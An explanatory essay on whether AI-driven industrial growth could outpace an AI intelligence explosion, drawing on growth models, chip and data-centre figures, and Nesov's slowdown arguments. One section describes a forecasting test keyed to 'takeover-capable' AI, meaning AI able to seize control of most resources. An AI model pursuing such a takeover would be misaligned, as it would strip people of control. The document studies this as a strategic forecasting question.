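# Could an Industrial Explosion Come Before an Intelligence Explosion?

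## What are the two explosions, and what would it mean for the industrial one to come first?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves AI so effectively that years of progress in capabilities take months or less. An industrial explosion is self-reinforcing growth of physical production, in which AI-run robots and factories build more robots and factories. Trammell and Korinek, economists who surveyed models of growth under AI, make nearly the same distinction between capital that can "self-improve" and capital that can "self-replicate".

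Most writers who expect both explosions expect the intelligence explosion first. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), for example, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a sequence in which AI takes over research, technology advances by a century in less than a decade, and industry then expands explosively. If the industrial explosion came first, chip production, electricity supply, data centres and robot manufacturing would grow very quickly while AI stayed near human ability.

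Takeoff is the transition from AI of about human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. It starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the mental work people do at a competitive cost, and ends with superintelligence. Compute is computing capacity for training and running AI, which analysts measure in operations (FLOP), chips or the electric power the chips draw. The compute buildout is the construction of chip factories, data centres and power supply for AI, whoever or whatever drives it.

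In an industrial explosion, factories produce workers, in the form of robots, as well as goods. An ordinary investment boom, however large, still relies on people to design the data centres, pour the concrete and decide whether to pay for another round. A company that wants to build twice as much needs roughly twice as many electricians, so the supply of electricians limits how fast it can build.

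### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

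Good wrote about machines in general, so his argument applies to machines that design better chips or chip factories just as well as to those that write better programs.

The argument also leaves the pace open, because it doesn't establish how quickly improvements become harder to find. Even if every machine improves on the last, progress slows down when the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the machines' ability to find them. Suppose a machine works twice as fast as its predecessor, but the next doubling takes three times as much work. That doubling then takes one and a half times as long as the one before it, and if the pattern holds, the delays keep growing. For software, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the outcome depends on whether doubling the research effort makes algorithms at least twice as good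 when the number of chips is constant. If it does, each doubling of the digital research force is enough to produce the next, and if it doesn't, the process peters out.

A software-driven takeoff is an intelligence explosion that comes from better algorithms and training alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. Forethought, a research institute in Oxford, examines this case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The worry is that if nobody has to build anything, a shortage of chips or electricity cannot hold the process back, and dangerous capabilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

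### Hanson's factories

In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, the economist Robin Hanson uses economic history to describe a different explosion. He divides the human past into three modes of growth. The doubling time was about a quarter of a million years for foragers, a thousand years for farmers and fifteen years for industrial society. If the next jump resembles the earlier ones, then sometime in roughly the next century the economy will shift, within about five years, to doubling every month or faster.

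Hanson then looks for a cause. Feedback loops are common. Denser cities, for example, produce more ideas, and some of those ideas lead to taller buildings, which make cities denser still. Almost none of these loops has ever changed the growth rate much, and Hanson sees no special reason to expect more from the loop in which intelligence improves intelligence. Factories, by contrast, can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. But the number of human workers grows far more slowly, and extra machines are of little use without people to run them, so growth today has to come mainly from innovation. A substitute for nearly all factory workers would remove that limit.

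Economists call the resulting economy an AK model, after its formula. In the usual textbook economy, output depends on capital and labour together, and with a fixed number of workers each extra machine adds less than the last. On the common assumption that capital earns a third of all income, doubling the machines raises output by only about 26 per cent. Now let machines do the work as well. Doubling them doubles everything that production needs, and output doubles too:

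Y = A × K

Here Y is output per year, K is the stock of capital (robots included) and A is the constant yearly output of one unit of capital. If the economy reinvests a share s of its output and capital wears out at a rate d, capital grows at the rate sA − d. That rate does not fall as the stock grows, and this growth requires no new inventions.

By the same formula, Hanson's monthly doubling needs a growth rate of about 8.3 per year. Machines would have to produce new machines, beyond those replacing worn-out ones, at a rate of about eight times their own value per year. A yearly doubling needs a rate of only 0.69. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other and found that a fully automated economy using existing production methods would double roughly once a year. Those tables cover factories and the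 mines, power stations and construction firms that supply them. A monthly doubling therefore looks too fast for anything near present technology, though even a yearly doubling would be far faster than historical growth.

Hanson also argues that if an intelligence explosion requires machines at least as smart as people, the factory explosion will come first, because machines able to replace factory workers will exist by then. The weak point is the phrase "as smart as people", which treats ability as a single level that a machine reaches all at once. A system might well learn to write code and run experiments inside a computer years before it can keep a steel mill running. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect machines to take over mental work before physical work, which is one reason they think the intelligence explosion will come first.

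### Three places where AI can feed back on itself

Good's general argument and Hanson's factories both fit into the scheme in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), which identifies three feedback loops based on which parts of AI development AI could take over.

In the software loop, AI writes better training algorithms, produces better training data and finds better ways to use a finished model. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done by engineers at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. This loop yields better chips from existing factories. In the chip production loop, robots build and run more chip factories (fabs) and do all the work of supplying them, including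 mining the raw materials.

| Loop | Main time lag | Explosion it could produce | Chance that progress would accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new leading model | Software intelligence explosion | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months, to bring a new technology into fabs and print a stock of chips | AI-technology intelligence explosion, together with the software loop | About 75% |
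| Chip production | Years, to build new fabs | Full-stack intelligence explosion, together with both other loops | About 90% |

The percentages are the judgement of Davidson and colleagues, who drew on past returns to research and left out human obstacles such as regulation and war. "Accelerate" here means specifically that each step up in capability comes sooner than the last.

The chip production loop is the slowest, but it is also the most likely to accelerate. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, at least while raw materials hold out, whereas software progress depends on how fast good ideas run out, which nobody knows. Considered alone, the chip production loop has estimated odds of about 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for software. This is a large part of why an industry-first order is worth considering, because the chip production loop would still be available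 if the software loop proved too weak to sustain itself.

But software has more room to grow. Davidson and colleagues measure progress in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware. They estimate that software could add about 13 factors of ten before reaching physical limits, chip technology about 6 and chip production about 5. An industry that captured all the sun's energy from space could add another 9. If a software loop did keep going, it could therefore make a great deal of progress before anyone finished building a new fab.

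The two explosions overlap in the chip production loop. Robots that build fabs are part of an industrial explosion, and the compute from those fabs contributes to the growth of intelligence. On this scheme, an industry-first history would end in a full-stack intelligence explosion. Davidson and colleagues sketch three possible paths, and in two of them AI becomes significantly superhuman only after long delays and industrial expansion. They say strategists have given those two paths little thought.

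### What "first" could mean

People who disagree about the order may be answering different questions: which process starts first, which grows faster, or which first changes the world outside the companies that build AI. A made-up history shows how these questions can have different answers.

Suppose a laboratory automates its AI research in January 2031. Its software doubles in efficiency every month until July, a 64-fold gain that would have taken nearly four years at the recent pace of about threefold a year. Progress then stalls for lack of compute, and the government forbids the laboratory to release the new models. In 2032, manufacturers open plants where AI-run robots build more robots. There are a million robots at first, and the number doubles every year. By 2039 there are 128 million, they are building power stations and chip factories across several countries, and daily life has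 changed a good deal. In 2040 the new chips reach the laboratory, and its AI begins to improve again, this time without stalling.

In this history, the intelligence explosion started first and grew much faster while it lasted, but industry changed the world first. Industry also came before the most important period of AI progress, since the burst of 2031 led to nothing on its own. Davidson and Hadshar write that the industrial explosion will start later and proceed more slowly at first. Their claim is about starting dates and speeds, so this history is consistent with it.

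Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes possible paths for AI's impact on the world. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly brings superintelligence to an otherwise familiar world. In a "turbocharged economy", AI agents drive growth in many sectors, society learns by trial and error to live with them, and an intelligence explosion begins in earnest only later. The turbocharged economy need not include an industrial explosion in the strict sense, because it could rely on human builders and AI office workers, with no factory that reproduces itself.

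### Three theses under one name

The claim that industry comes first also covers at least three different forecasts, and evidence for one can leave the others untouched.

In the most modest of them, investors pay for an enormous buildout before AI can automate AI research. Much of this has already happened. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip, with hundreds of billions of dollars a year behind it. But this growth still depends on human builders and investors, and Epoch AI expects that after a few more years further scaling would require an economic transformation. The buildout may even favour software in the end, because it leaves a compute overhang, a large stock of existing chips that a new algorithm could use at once. A late breakthrough would therefore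 spread faster than an early one.

A bolder forecast starts from slow-learning AGI, which reasons faster than people across most tasks but gains lasting new skills only when a new model is trained. It could run factories and design robots while its own improvement was limited by the pace of training runs. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), Vladimir Nesov describes a world in which such AI sets off an industrial explosion years before any software-driven takeoff.

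An industrial explosion that came first would still require very capable AI, because something has to replace the engineers, planners and machine operators. In this scenario, such AI does not immediately lead to a software-driven takeoff. Binder's calculation also assumes AGI, but no recursive self-improvement and no other new technology. This is enough to show that an industrial explosion does not logically depend on an intelligence explosion. The two might still occur together in practice, and Binder expects frozen technology to be the first of his assumptions to fail, within a few doublings. The AI required is less capable than superintelligence. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts from 2026, Binder sets the threshold at AI that can do essentially all remote work, and reports that the models of the time could not do his own work.

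The remaining forecast, which is more about importance than timing, holds that automating the whole economy matters more than automating AI research, because most of the gains come from AI doing ordinary jobs and from the investment those jobs pay for. 80,000 Hours associates this view mainly with economists. They expect chips and robotic workers to drive most of the acceleration over five to twenty years, whereas the rival camp expects three to twelve months of explosive software progress, with industry following. 80,000 Hours gives the example of *GATE* (2025), an economic model in which AI takes over more tasks as compute grows, the extra output pays for more compute, and adjustment costs penalise expanding capital too quickly. In a model like this, intelligence and industry rise together, and one may never clearly overtake the other.

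A strong software loop would disprove the forecast that AGI will learn slowly, but not the forecast about investors. Conversely, no amount of spending on data centres can show that AGI will learn slowly.

### A test of the order

Greenblatt and Mallen, two AI safety researchers, propose massive compute automation as an event that an observer could date. It occurs when AI labour or AI revenue raises compute production more than tenfold above its existing trend. For example, if existing trends alone would multiply compute production by eight over three years, production would have to rise more than eightyfold in that time, with AI responsible for the difference.

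AI can be responsible for growth in chipmaking capacity in two ways. It can work directly on the chip supply chain, or it can earn enough money elsewhere to pay for new fabs. Speculative investment does not count, and neither does switching a fab from phone chips to AI chips, because that only reallocates existing capacity. In practice, growth would have a mix of these causes, so Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether AI's labour and earnings would have been enough without the speculative money. This rule keeps an investment boom from being mistaken for growth caused by AI, although applying it would take some disputable accounting.

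The test is then whether massive compute automation comes before or after AI reaches some dangerous level. Greenblatt and Mallen choose "takeover-capable" AI as that level, meaning AI that would have more than a 25 per cent chance of seizing control of most resources, alone or with human allies, if nobody else had powerful AI. If AI that dominates the best human experts arrives before 2040, they think it about 75 per cent likely that developers could reach the takeover-capable level without massive compute automation, and about 60 per cent likely that they would. These are personal estimates that they expect to revise. The threshold is also unclear. One commenter objected that a single company or country with a monopoly on powerful AI might already meet the definition.

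If very powerful AI arrived before the chip industry was transformed, that would not prove that a software-driven takeoff had happened. Greenblatt and Mallen list other routes to very powerful AI without a transformed chip industry, including a single large algorithmic advance and a one-off speed-up from automated research that never becomes explosive. If the chip industry was transformed first, that would not prove an industrial explosion either, because AI revenue could pay human crews to build the fabs, which would satisfy the definition without any self-reproducing factories. To tell that case from an industrial explosion, an observer would also have to count the robots and check how many people it still takes to build another one.

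## How fast are chips, power and data centres growing now, and what limits them?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. That is faster than the yearly doubling Binder calculated for a fully automated economy, even though people still design the chips, build the data centres and connect the cables. Growth this fast can come from machines making more machines. It can also come from investors and manufacturers moving money, factory space and workers into AI from elsewhere, but only until little is left to move.

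### Spending

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital goods in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald reports in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). They expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the whole year, up from the roughly $640 billion they expected in January. Some of this spending is unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses, but data centres account for most of the growth. In the United States, investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 per cent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

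Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) that an AI campus with one gigawatt (GW) of capacity costs $41 billion, roughly two-thirds of it for computing equipment. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. He expects American developers to complete 183 GW by 2032. Together with work on later projects, this would cost about $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 per cent of GDP a year. No earlier American boom, whether in canals, railways, electrification, highways or telecommunications, took as large a share of the economy.

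Until recently, the big technology companies could pay for their data centres out of earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh expects these companies, including Oracle, to make more than $800 billion of capital investments in 2026, exceeding their operating cash flow for the first time. They are turning to leases, joint ventures and private credit, so outside investors could lose money if a tenant fails, the chips become outdated or construction runs late.

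So far, money doesn't seem to be the tightest limit. Epoch AI studied how Anthropic pays for its compute and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. In its latest forecast, in October, Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering capacity to it.

### Chips and the largest sites

Analysts usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents. They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Sales* database uses this unit, warns that a chip's real performance can differ from its specifications.

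By this measure, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect only a lull before Nvidia starts reporting sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

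The largest data centres now have the power capacity of a big city such as San Diego, which draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. In November 2026, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 1,037 MW of IT power (power for computing hardware, excluding cooling). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. These site figures are estimates from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and about four in five such estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The largest project it lists as under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028.

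Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months. The record for computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because newer chips do more work per watt. Colossus 2 was due to set a record of 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that Meta's Hyperion site would reach 3.7 million in January 2028. At that rate, the record for computing capacity would double about every ten months, compared with every seven so far.

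### The gap between the United States and China

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The company doesn't publish the site's capacity, so Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated it from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on and around each building, calculated how much heat those units could remove, and used that to infer how much power the computers inside could draw. Blurred, coloured images of the cooling fans showed which buildings were running. They used Huawei's chip sales over time to estimate which chips filled the racks.

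The Huawei Horinger data centre has an estimated computing capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity, and the top of the interval is about 13 per cent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also give each site's power and cost, which can show where the gap comes from.

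| | Colossus 2 | Horinger |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (H100-equivalents) | 1,112,000 | 81,000 |
| IT power | 946 MW | 170 MW |
| Capital cost | $35.8 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Compute per megawatt | about 1,180 | about 480 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | about $32,000 | about $79,000 |

The fourteenfold gap exists because Colossus 2 has five to six times as much power and about two and a half times as much computing per megawatt. The difference per megawatt comes from the chips, since Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100 and the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 do about 2.5 times the work of an H100.

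Horinger is only one site, though Cottier and Bye found just two others in China likely to match or slightly exceed it. The national figures show a similar pattern. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The countries are much closer in total data-centre capacity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count 56 GW in the United States by the end of 2026 and more than 24 GW in China. China can evidently build and power data centres, but it lacks advanced chips.

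American export controls keep the best chips and chipmaking tools out of China, and Huawei cannot fill the gap alone. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Huawei's main constraint in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM. Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to cut that ratio to 11 by 2028, but by then Nvidia will get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei, up from nearly three. Huawei's processors will therefore increasingly limit its output.

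### What holds up the supply chain

Chipmakers need ASML's EUV machines to print advanced chips on silicon wafers, so ASML's deliveries limit how many of these chips the world can make. That limit is rising. In July 2026, ASML raised its forecasts and TSMC planned to invest another $100 billion in the United States, according to press reports listed in Pethokoukis's *FP! Week In Review #41* (2026). But Vladimir Nesov, who forecasts an industrial explosion (see the previous section), points out that the number of EUV machines does not double every year, while AI compute has been doing so.

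A chipmaker that buys more machines also needs more cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where the machines operate. TSMC is short of cleanroom space in 2026 and 2027. A new fab takes years to build, so a manufacturer has to commit to its 2029 capacity long before it knows what AI companies will order that year. It risks a chip shortage if it builds too little, and expensive unused cleanrooms if it builds too much and the boom ends.

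Finished processors then need HBM and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit. In 2025 these may have been the tighter limit. One commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) estimated that AI used only 5 to 10 per cent of TSMC's leading-edge capacity and was taking over the rest as fast as memory and packaging allowed. A year later Nesov judged that AI had already taken most of TSMC's capacity. These are rough estimates from different people and may not cover the same production lines. If they are roughly right, much of the recent growth came from chipmakers giving AI a larger share of existing factories. Going from a tenth of the capacity to all of it allows a one-time tenfold increase.

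Data centres are quicker to build than fabs. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI. Electricity is harder to get that quickly. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the power used by the state of New York. Van Nieuwerburgh considers access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites to be as important to AI's expansion as advances in chips and models.

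Some developers therefore generate their own power. To get Colossus 2 running quickly, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where Epoch AI thinks it may have expected faster approval. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and two environmental law groups sued, alleging that the company was running the turbines without permits. The plaintiffs believed there were 33 turbines, the state regulator later confirmed 46, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down, xAI replied that its data centres could not currently function without them. Turbines let a developer avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they need their own permits, and a court can order them shut down.

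Expanding chip production, power and data centres also takes skilled workers, from lithography engineers to electricians. Nesov counts skilled labour, alongside EUV machines, among the limits that will constrain growth after 2028. Contractors can hire from housebuilding or other industries, but that leaves those industries short of workers, and training replacements takes years. Labour is the limit that matters most to the question of an industrial explosion, because it is the one that capable robots would remove.

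Local opposition has also begun to slow construction. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres, a one-year halt on very large ones. Around the same time, JPMorgan warned that the backlash was becoming financially material. Pethokoukis, a strong supporter of the buildout, expects developers to keep building if it remains profitable, but more slowly and at greater cost. A moratorium in one state mostly moves projects to another, but a dozen would be harder to avoid because the developers most in a hurry have already taken the sites where power is easy to get.

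### Why growth may slow after 2028

Nesov has given two arguments for a slowdown, one about money and a later one about chips. In the first, Nesov compares the computers that companies use to train their leading models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Nesov expected the Abilene site to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, with about 160 times the raw computing speed. That is growth of about 3.55 times a year. Better hardware provides about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and the rest of the growth comes from bigger budgets.

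If budgets kept growing as they had been, the leading training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov called the $140 billion system barely plausible and thought the $770 billion one probably couldn't happen unless AI had by then become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, the computing power of training systems grows only as hardware improves, by 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. It would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that at 1.4-fold a year would take another 22 years.

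Since then the money has kept coming, and Nesov now places the limit in the chip factories. His later argument is easiest to follow as a product of three quantities:

new compute per year = EUV machines × wafers per machine × compute per wafer

For decades, most growth came from the last of these, because each generation of smaller transistors packed more computing onto the same silicon. Transistors now barely shrink. Newer manufacturing processes also need more EUV exposures for each wafer, so each machine processes fewer wafers a year. If a new process put 20 per cent more computing on each wafer but needed 20 per cent more EUV time, a given set of machines would produce no more computing in a year than before. Further growth therefore depends on adding machines. While AI was taking capacity from phones and laptops, chipmakers could increase AI compute much faster than ASML could deliver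 machines. Once AI has nearly all the capacity, AI compute can grow only about as fast as the number of machines.

Nesov expects this to slow the growth of yearly chip production from 2028 or 2029. He expects growth in the total stock to slow more sharply from about 2032, when the chips that companies retire begin to offset the ones they buy. An invented example illustrates the delay. Suppose yearly chip output grows 2.5-fold a year until 2028, when it is set at 100, and 1.2-fold a year afterwards, and every chip lasts exactly five years.

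| Year | New compute | Retired compute | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100 | 1 | 165 | 2.5-fold |
| 2029 | 120 | 3 | 282 | 1.7-fold |
| 2030 | 144 | 6 | 420 | 1.5-fold |
| 2031 | 173 | 16 | 577 | 1.4-fold |
| 2032 | 207 | 40 | 744 | 1.3-fold |
| 2033 | 249 | 100 | 893 | 1.2-fold |

For the first few years the stock still grows quickly, because each year's output is large relative to all earlier output and hardly any old chips leave service. By 2033 the large number of chips made in 2028 all wear out at once, and retirements offset 40 per cent of new production. Epoch AI can reasonably leave retirements out of its current totals because, while output grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips bought five years ago amount to about 1 per cent of this year's purchases. The lifetime of AI chips is disputed, and longer lifetimes would delay the second slowdown.

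Nesov expects developers to train the largest models of 2031 on about 10 GW of chips. A thousand times as much compute, with the same chips, would need 10,000 GW, about three times the world's present average electricity consumption. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price of $41 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $410 trillion, more than three years of the world's economic output. Nesov concludes that compute on that scale is out of reach without an industrial explosion, however much investors are willing to spend.

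### The dispute over the slowdown

The most direct objection to Nesov is that chipmakers can adjust to demand. TSMC did not foresee how many chips AI companies would want in 2026 and 2027, but it can see the demand now and has time to build cleanrooms for 2028 and 2029. That would address a shortage of cleanrooms, but Nesov replies that EUV machines limit output more than fabs do. Even a chipmaker that plans perfectly can only fill its cleanrooms with the machines ASML is able to make. One could argue that ASML will plan ahead too, and its raised forecasts support this. But to sustain anything like the present growth in compute, ASML would have to more than double its customers' total EUV capacity every year, and its lens and laser suppliers would have to expand just as fast.

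Other critics point to new designs. Nvidia plans a new architecture, Feynman, for 2028, and better packaging and faster memory should follow it. Nesov answers that better packaging joins together more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, but doesn't produce more of them. This seems right for raw operations but is less convincing for useful work, which also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. In Epoch AI's research, an index of the world's capacity for running AI agents that accounts for both factors grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Better designs could keep adding useful capacity for some time after growth in raw operations slows.

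Nvidia's own difficulties need not hold back the world's chip supply, because other suppliers can grow. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled its shipments of TPU compute between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, and the number of chips rose by about 65 per cent. But TSMC makes both TPUs and Nvidia's chips with the same EUV machines, so Google's gain comes largely from the same production capacity. China would be a separate source, but Huawei is too far behind.

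Some commenters accept the slowdown and dispute only its depth. One replaced Nesov's budget calculation with one based on supply, in which hardware improves 1.35-fold a year, chip production grows 1.65-fold, and the largest training run's share of the world's chips grows 1.5-fold. Together these give growth of a little over 3.3-fold a year, close to Nesov's rate for the present. After the slowdown, the commenter expected production to grow 1.3-fold a year and hardware to improve 1.2-fold, for a combined 1.56-fold. At that rate, another 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years instead of 22. The commenter also suggested that chip designers would have to cut their profit margins when demand fell. Nesov replied in the comments to *Slowdown After 2028* that margins make up at most about 60 per cent of the cost of a training system, and that removing them would save fewer than three of the 22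 years.

Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects capital spending to rise from a little over $1 trillion in 2026 to more than $2 trillion in 2028. He gave these figures in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026), an August interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The podcast's introduction puts the total for AI at over $10 trillion by the end of the decade. This is consistent with the two annual figures, since spending that doubles every two years from $1 trillion in 2026 would reach $4 trillion in 2030 and total about $11 trillion over the five years.

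This forecast can be reconciled with Nesov's, because spending could reach $10 trillion while the number of wafers grew at the modest pace Nesov predicts. Spending that doubles every two years grows about 41 per cent a year, half the rate of increase in the latest quarterly spending. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year, the computing power bought will grow about twofold a year, compared with 2.5-fold today. If chips stay scarce while AI companies bid against one another, prices will rise and the computing power bought will grow even more slowly.

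Patel's forecast is a bigger problem for Nesov's older argument. In 2025 Nesov doubted that budgets could keep growing past about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. By Patel's account, something like that success has begun. He says a megawatt of computing costs roughly $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly pay for new compute out of revenue. The argument about chips is stronger, and its prediction can be checked against ASML's deliveries. On that argument, some slowdown looks likely around 2028 to 2030, unless AI itself speeds up the building of fabs and lithography machines. The depth of the slowdown is much less certain, because small differences in yearly growth compound into very different totals by 2040.

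### A boom or an explosion?

Fast growth alone does not show that an industrial explosion has started, because a small sector can grow very fast by drawing on the larger economy around it. American investment in computing infrastructure doubled from 0.7 to 1.4 per cent of GDP without much strain on the rest of the country. Four more doublings of that share would take it above 22 per cent, about as much as all US investment today. An industrial explosion would not run into this limit in the same way, because the economy it drew on would be growing too.

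In *Why America's AI Boom Isn't an Industrial Boom*, an opinion article for *TIME*, Singhal, Kortis and Mischke (2026) find that the AI boom is real but has yet to reshape investment across the broader industrial economy. Figures in McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* support this. In the three years after ChatGPT's launch, American investment in data centres tripled and technology investment overall grew by half. Yet total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP, because many other kinds of investment fell relative to GDP.

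Flat investment doesn't by itself rule out the beginnings of an explosion. A country converting its car plants to make robots might show much the same pattern for a few years, as one sector grew and others shrank. The nature of the shortages is stronger evidence that an explosion hasn't begun. Cleanrooms, turbines, grid connections and skilled workers are scarce because people and existing factories can't supply them quickly enough, and nothing suggests that the new data centres have made any of them much easier to produce. AI chips help engineers design the next AI chips, but they don't yet do physical work such as pouring concrete or assembling lithography machines.

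The buildout also fails Greenblatt and Mallen's test, which requires production to rise more than tenfold above trend. The trend of 2.5-fold growth a year multiplies production by about 16 over three years, so passing the test would take an increase of more than 160-fold. Current growth is only on trend, and it has slowed since 2023. The test also excludes growth funded by speculative money, and the buildout is getting closer to meeting that condition if Anthropic and OpenAI now pay for much of their new compute with revenue from their models. A boom funded by revenue can last much longer than one that depends on investors' hopes, though it still needs human crews.

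The most direct sign of self-reinforcing growth would be a fall in the human labour needed for each new gigawatt of data centre or each new fab, including labour in the factories that supply it. Labour per unit would have to fall about as fast as construction rose, because the number of skilled workers can't double every year. Supplies of the slowest-growing inputs would also grow faster. If ASML's output of EUV machines and the output of turbine factories began to double yearly with little extra staff, moving resources from other uses could no longer explain the growth, because there is no stock of idle EUV machines.

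Prices would also help distinguish the two cases. In a boom, buyers compete for a limited supply, so turbines and memory get more expensive as volume rises. When machines expand the supply themselves, volume should rise while most capital goods get cheaper, though land and raw materials would probably be exceptions.

For the economy as a whole, the most useful measure is output per unit of capital, which stays constant in the AK model but falls as machines multiply in an economy that still needs people to run them. If the capital stock grew by 30 or 40 per cent a year for a few years while employment hardly changed and output kept pace with capital, it would be very hard to explain the growth as an investment boom.

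## How could industry explode while AI research stays slow?

Nesov's 2026 post *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* gives the fullest account of how slow-learning AGI could lead industry to take off before AI research does. It seems natural to expect the opposite order, because an industrial explosion needs AI that can do most of the work people do, and AI that capable ought to be able to do AI research too.

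### Thinking quickly and learning slowly

Nesov estimates that language models produce text at 100 to 1,000 times human speed, but they gain lasting new skills much more slowly. Producing text doesn't change a model's weights, the numbers that hold its knowledge and skills. To change them, developers have to train the model again, and a round of training takes weeks to months.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Nesov expects AI to take over designing the tasks and graders, and the rest of model-building, between 2028 and 2032. A model would find a kind of problem it handles badly, write exercises for the missing skill, and train its successor on them. If a skill is hard to grade, the model could practise related skills that are easier to check.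 Nesov calls this "prosaic RSI" because AI would build better AI with methods companies already use. The result would be slow-learning AGI that could eventually learn almost anything.

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion is that chips are faster than brains, so AI that can do research at all will soon do it much faster than humanity. Nesov objects that inventions build on each other. Researchers take one step beyond what they understand, and once they have absorbed the result, they can see the next step. A very clever model might take a longer step in an afternoon than any person could, but it can't make the result part of its own skills until the next round of training.

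Suppose an invention needs twenty steps, each of which depends on the one before. Human researchers need a year for each step, or twenty years in all. An AI system needs one day to find each step and three months of training to absorb it, so it finishes in about five years. It finds each step 365 times as fast as human researchers but completes the invention only about four times as fast. If absorbing each step took four rounds of training instead of one, the AI system would also need about twenty years.

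A model can also learn without training, by writing notes and reading them later. Nesov's argument therefore works only if notes are a poor substitute for trained skill, as reading about surgery is for practising it. AI agents' performance on large budgets is some evidence that they are. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, agents outperform people on low budgets but fall behind on high ones, because the returns to spending on agents diminish faster. This could be because agents start fast but can't build on their results, but it could also have other causes, such as small errors that pile up. METR's examples are tests from 2024 and 2025, and it expects the pattern to stop holding at some point.

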